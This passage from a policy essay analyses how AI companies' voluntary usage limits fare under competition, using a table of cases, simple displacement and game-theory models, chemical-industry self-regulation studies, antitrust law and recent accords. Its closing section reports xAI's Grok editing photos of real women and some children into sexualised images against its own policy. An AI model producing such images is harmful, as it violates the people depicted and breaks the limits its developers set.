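| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms | Anthropic | Anthropic, in part | Anthropic closes accounts, and resellers replace them | Yes, to Chinese models | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account |
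| Amazon's pause on police face matching | Amazon | The police force | Amazon could end service | Yes, to NEC, Clearview and others | Very little |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Google | Google's staff | Protests and resignations | Yes, Palantir and others took over Maven | Some defence contracts |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI would not say | Probably | Possible defence contracts |
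| Meta's military ban for Llama | Meta | Only the user | Meta could end the licence, but the user keeps the model | No need to | Very little |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | Microsoft | The customer, and perhaps some local staff | Microsoft switched off services after press reports | Yes, reportedly to another cloud company | Some Israeli business |
| Anthropic's two Pentagon limits | Both sides, by agreement | The Pentagon | Anthropic could sue or withhold the next model | Yes, within about seven months | The contract, and exclusion from other Pentagon work |
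| OpenAI's Pentagon limits | Both sides, by agreement | OpenAI, in part | OpenAI says it could end the contract | Yes, to Google or xAI | Public criticism and a resignation |
| Restricted release of hacking models | The developer | The developer, in part | The user loses access | Partly, because rival models came within weeks but had safeguards | Sales to most customers |

A company could change eight of these ten limits without asking anyone. The Pentagon limits were in agreements with the customer, but the customer was also the party that the limits restrained, and it would gladly have agreed to loosen them. Such an agreement stops the customer from changing the rules alone. It does not protect the public if both sides want to drop them.

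Companies enforced their rules best when they ran the service themselves and watched how customers used it. When only the customer could see a breach, the company depended on the customer's honesty or on a leak.

Cost explains some of the differences in how long the limits lasted. Amazon had little reason to drop a pause that cost it almost nothing, while Google and OpenAI loosened their rules as defence work became more attractive. This pattern fits Anthropic least, since it kept two expensive limits. It also doesn't fit Meta, which made a large exception to a ban that cost it little.

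Ten cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a random sample. Most became public because somebody protested, leaked documents or went to court. If a company quietly refused a customer who then gave up, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### How much a refusal prevents

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates why displacement matters so much. Let *e* be the share of forbidden attempts that the company stops, and *s* the share of the stopped users who succeed elsewhere. Then:

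share of the forbidden use prevented = *e* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and the company stops 800 of them, so *e* is 0.8. If 90% of the stopped attempts succeed with another supplier, that is 720 of the 800, and the limit has prevented 80 uses, or 8% of all attempts. If only 20% succeed elsewhere, it has prevented 640, or 64%.

In the first situation, better enforcement hardly helps. If a company improved its classifiers until it stopped every attempt, the share prevented would rise from 8% to 10%. Improving enforcement is worthwhile mainly when users have few alternatives.

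Some real cases lie near the extremes. Google withdrew completely from Maven, so *e* was 1, but other companies took over nearly all the work, so *s* was close to 1 and the withdrawal prevented almost nothing. The Chinese researchers who used Llama met no obstacle, so *e* was 0. The sheriff's office in Oregon, which has no recorded replacement for Amazon's software, is a rare case with a high *e* and a low *s*.

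One willing supplier is enough to make *s* high. Suppose a refused customer can try *n* other suppliers, and each independently has a chance *r* of refusing too. The customer fails only if all of them refuse, so *s* = 1 − *r*ⁿ. Even if each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing, a customer with five to try succeeds 67% of the time, and one with ten succeeds 89% of the time.

The model has two important gaps. It counts every attempt equally, although the attackers who get past a company's safeguards are often the most skilled and may do most of the damage. It also leaves out delay and quality. The Pentagon's eventual replacement of Claude would count as complete displacement, even though it took seven months. For hacking models, the restriction's only purpose was to gain a delay of a few months.

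### Why dropping a limit can pay

Another invented example shows why a company might drop a limit that it would prefer to keep. Two firms sell similar models, and each can hold a limit or drop it. The numbers are their profits:

| | Rival holds | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds** | Firm 3, rival 3 | Firm 1, rival 4 |
| **Firm drops** | Firm 4, rival 1 | Firm 2, rival 2 |

If the rival keeps its limit, the firm earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its limit, the firm earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. The firm therefore earns 1 more by dropping its limit, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms drop their limits and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if both had kept them.

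Anything that makes dropping worse or holding better by more than 1 reverses the result. A firm will hold if:

penalty for dropping + reward for holding − penalty for holding > 1

A law can penalise a company for dropping a limit, and it applies to rivals as well. Customers can also penalise a company for dropping a limit or reward it for keeping one. Claude rose in Apple's App Store rankings after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and OpenAI strengthened its own contract within days of being criticised. Staff can put pressure on a company by resigning or protesting, as Google found in 2018, though protests there had much less effect by 2024.

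Amodei thinks companies gain more from keeping a limit than most people suppose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff spreads good practices from one company to others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

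This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and he names no practice that spread this way. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

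A government that buys AI can strengthen or weaken firms' incentive to hold their limits. Suppose customers and staff together raise the payoff from holding by 1.5, so that both firms hold. If the government then excludes firms that hold, reducing the payoff for each by 2, a firm again does better by dropping its limit, this time by 1.5. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had roughly this effect on other suppliers' incentives. The General Services Administration's final clause slightly strengthens the incentive to hold, because it requires contractors to report weakened safeguards.

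Real firms differ more than the two in the table. Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems in February 2026, so users there could not switch to another model at once. A company with a much better product can keep a limit for longer than one whose customers can switch the same day, though this advantage shrinks as competitors catch up.

Moral commitment is also hard to fit into the table. Anthropic risked far more by refusing the Pentagon than it could reasonably have expected to gain, which suggests that its leaders did not treat the limits as something to trade for commercial gain. They may find that position harder to keep now that the company has outside shareholders. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial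 interests.

Finally, the table shows only the firms' profits. If both firms keep a bad limit, they may profit while the public is worse off. The Pentagon would say that two suppliers that both refuse a lawful military use are obstructing an elected government.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies acknowledge this problem in their promises about developing and releasing models. Competition affects these promises in much the same way as it affects usage limits.

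OpenAI said in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its safety rules, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

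According to Semafor, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. That week, Anthropic gave up one commitment because of competition but kept two others at great commercial risk.

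The case for conditional promises is that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. If the danger comes from the world's most advanced model, one company's decision not to build it makes little difference if another company does. This argument is weaker for most usage limits. A company that refuses to help track protesters has at least not taken part, even if a competitor agrees to help.

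A condition can also work in the other direction. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company doesn't have to act until its competitors do. If every company sets this condition, they could all pause together or all wait for someone else to begin.

The two-firm example can show when conditional promises should work. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's. Each promises to hold as long as the other does, and to drop its limit permanently if the other breaks the agreement. A firm that always holds earns 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A firm that secretly drops its limit earns 4 a year until its rival finds out, after *k* years, and 2 a year from then on. That is worth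 (4 − 2*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Holding is at least as good when:

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2

If *d* is 0.7 and the rival finds out after one year, the left side is 0.7 and both firms keep the limit. If the rival takes two years, the left side is 0.49 and a firm gains slightly by cheating. Quick detection can therefore matter as much as good intentions. But detection can be slow, as when Unit 8200 reportedly stored calls on Azure for more than three years before journalists exposed it.

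The value of *d* may also be low in AI. A company that expects this year's lead to decide the whole market will care much less about what its rivals do to it later. Conditional promises are therefore least reliable when the race is closest, which is also when they would be most useful.

### What voluntary rules did for the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on voluntary rules, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990, 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% ten years earlier. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme, Responsible Care, and required all its members to join.

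Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

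Firms that joined the programme polluted more for their size and type than firms that did not, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some statistical models they improved significantly more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not noticeably speed up its members' progress.

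King and Lenox suggest two reasons. Dirty firms may join because membership makes them look like everyone else, and any member may adopt the required procedures on paper without doing the expensive work behind them. Both are easier when outsiders cannot tell members apart.

In the industry's favour, its total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Firms outside the programme improved faster after it began, possibly because it drew attention to them. The programme also covered things King and Lenox did not measure, such as accidents and emergency planning. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

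A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership in the programme raised a plant's pollution intensity by 15.1%. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of joining from the kinds of firm that choose to join.

By then the industry had changed its rules. In 2002 it answered critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It made outside certification mandatory from 2005. However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared members with other plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary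 Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019).

That result is disappointing for anyone who hopes audits will fix voluntary AI rules. One possible explanation is that an auditor can confirm that a factory has the right procedures even if its emissions stay the same. The industry still promotes its audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities are audited and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. The report does not compare members with other companies, so the fall may have nothing to do with the programme.

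The American nuclear industry seems to have done better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, its companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox cite, judged the institute highly successful. There were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish a plant that ignored the institute. The institute once passed its assessment to the regulator, which then ordered a shutdown.

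The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no equivalent regulator backing them. They are also harder to study. King and Lenox could measure pollution because the law required factories to report it, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how often customers use AI models for forbidden purposes.

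### What AI companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as safety testing, security and research on risks to society. These cover the companies' own conduct, so they are only indirect evidence on usage limits, but they show how AI companies behave when nobody enforces a promise.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. They searched for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

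The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than most. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in the first round also did better than second-round signers, 69% to 45%.

Companies did best on commitments that also helped sell their products. All 16 published what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government. Eleven companies showed no evidence of protecting their models' parameters from theft in the ways they had promised. The paper gives two different average scores for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower one.

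A company could have kept its word and still scored low, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores are misleading, because companies that made no images or sound automatically passed the tests on labelling them. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no comparison with companies that made none. The better performers might have done the same without signing.

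It does show how little the public can learn. More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could find evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

### Joint limits and antitrust law

If a company benefits from dropping a limit only because a rival might drop it first, the rivals could agree to keep it, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

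Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An AI company would much prefer the rule of reason, but even that might not help. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding endangered public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that the rule of reason leaves no room for an argument that competition is itself unsafe.

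A joint usage limit could cause similar trouble. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed that none of them would supply the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance, the government could have called this a boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city raised their fees. A refusal on moral grounds might fare better than one made for money, but few companies would want to be the test case.

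Companies can still lobby jointly for a law, share some information about threats, and adopt similar limits if each decides independently. An existing statute on joint research also offers some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial. Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination are allowed, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Lawfare has suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce, without waiting for Congress, that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

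Amodei raised the issue again on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps to slow AI development so that safety work could keep up. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver.

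Dario Amodei's competitors responded politely but promised less than he did. Altman agreed with the general idea and said OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Critics warned of a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic by crushing new companies that could not afford to comply. It also questioned the evaluators' independence and reported that Anthropic was paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow,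 and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

When AI companies agree to slow down, it is reasonable to suspect a cartel, because the agreement can also save them money and keep newcomers out. There is much less reason for suspicion when they agree on a narrow limit, such as a ban on tracking protesters, which would not reduce the number of models on sale or raise their price. The best protection against a cartel is for a public body to set the limit, because the companies would then have nothing to agree on among themselves and would not need an exemption from competition law.

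### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei had moved closer to that position by 30 November, when he published the second essay. He said that self-regulation was not enough because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wanted a law that applied only to the most advanced developers, which partly answers the complaint about small companies.

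The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

Acting on its own, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and began moving more than 100 extra staff to areas such as safety. It is also testing its own waiting period of only 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Diario TI reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

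The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what we would expect from the two-firm example. Anthropic is willing to wait a short time alone, and much longer if its competitors have to wait too. This suggests how much restraint one company can sustain by itself, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

None of Amodei's five principles would directly forbid mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if Congress adopted all of them, Anthropic and the Pentagon would still have to settle the company's two limits between themselves.

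### The White House accord and California's law

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee would oversee the process.

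Outside auditors would be an improvement, but the accord has no legal force. It does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who inspects it and how. The chemical industry's experience suggests that audits arranged this way may not change much. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and a president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

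The accord is mainly about whether models behave as their developers intend. It contains no ban on surveillance or autonomous weapons, so a company could comply with it fully while selling its models for both. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other companies' models as well as their own, did not sign.

The signatories accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law. As of December 2026, Congress had not done so. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the chances of a stricter law, though Trump could veto it.

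California law gives some voluntary promises legal force. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

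This is a useful compromise between a company's private rule and an ordinary law, because the company writes the rule but cannot secretly ignore it. If a similar duty had covered usage policies, OpenAI could not have quietly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in 2024 and left journalists to notice. The $1 million fine is small, less than an hour's revenue for Anthropic at the rate it was earning in February 2026. The Act, as passed in 2025, also lets companies decide whether an outsider audits them.

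### What happened when Grok allowed sexual images

In most of these cases, a company refused something its competitors would supply. Musk's company xAI did the opposite. Around the end of 2025, users of his social network X discovered that xAI's Grok chatbot would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic images of real people, but Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures on request and posted them publicly.

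Other leading chatbots generally refused such requests, but this did little to help the victims once one popular service complied. In the first model, Grok's compliance made *s* very high for the other companies' limits.

Governments reacted within weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Amendments to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in July, also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review.

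The threat of being blocked or fined made it more expensive for xAI to drop the limit, and the EU ban now does the same for any company that might copy xAI. A developer that already refused these requests loses nothing by obeying the ban, and no longer has to worry about losing customers to a developer that accepts them. The ban will be harder to enforce against people who run open-weight image models on their own computers.

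Regulators could act quickly partly because anyone on X could see the pictures and the women in them could complain. When an agency uses a language model to track someone, that person will usually never find out, so a legal ban on such tracking would also need inspectors who can see how the agency uses the model.
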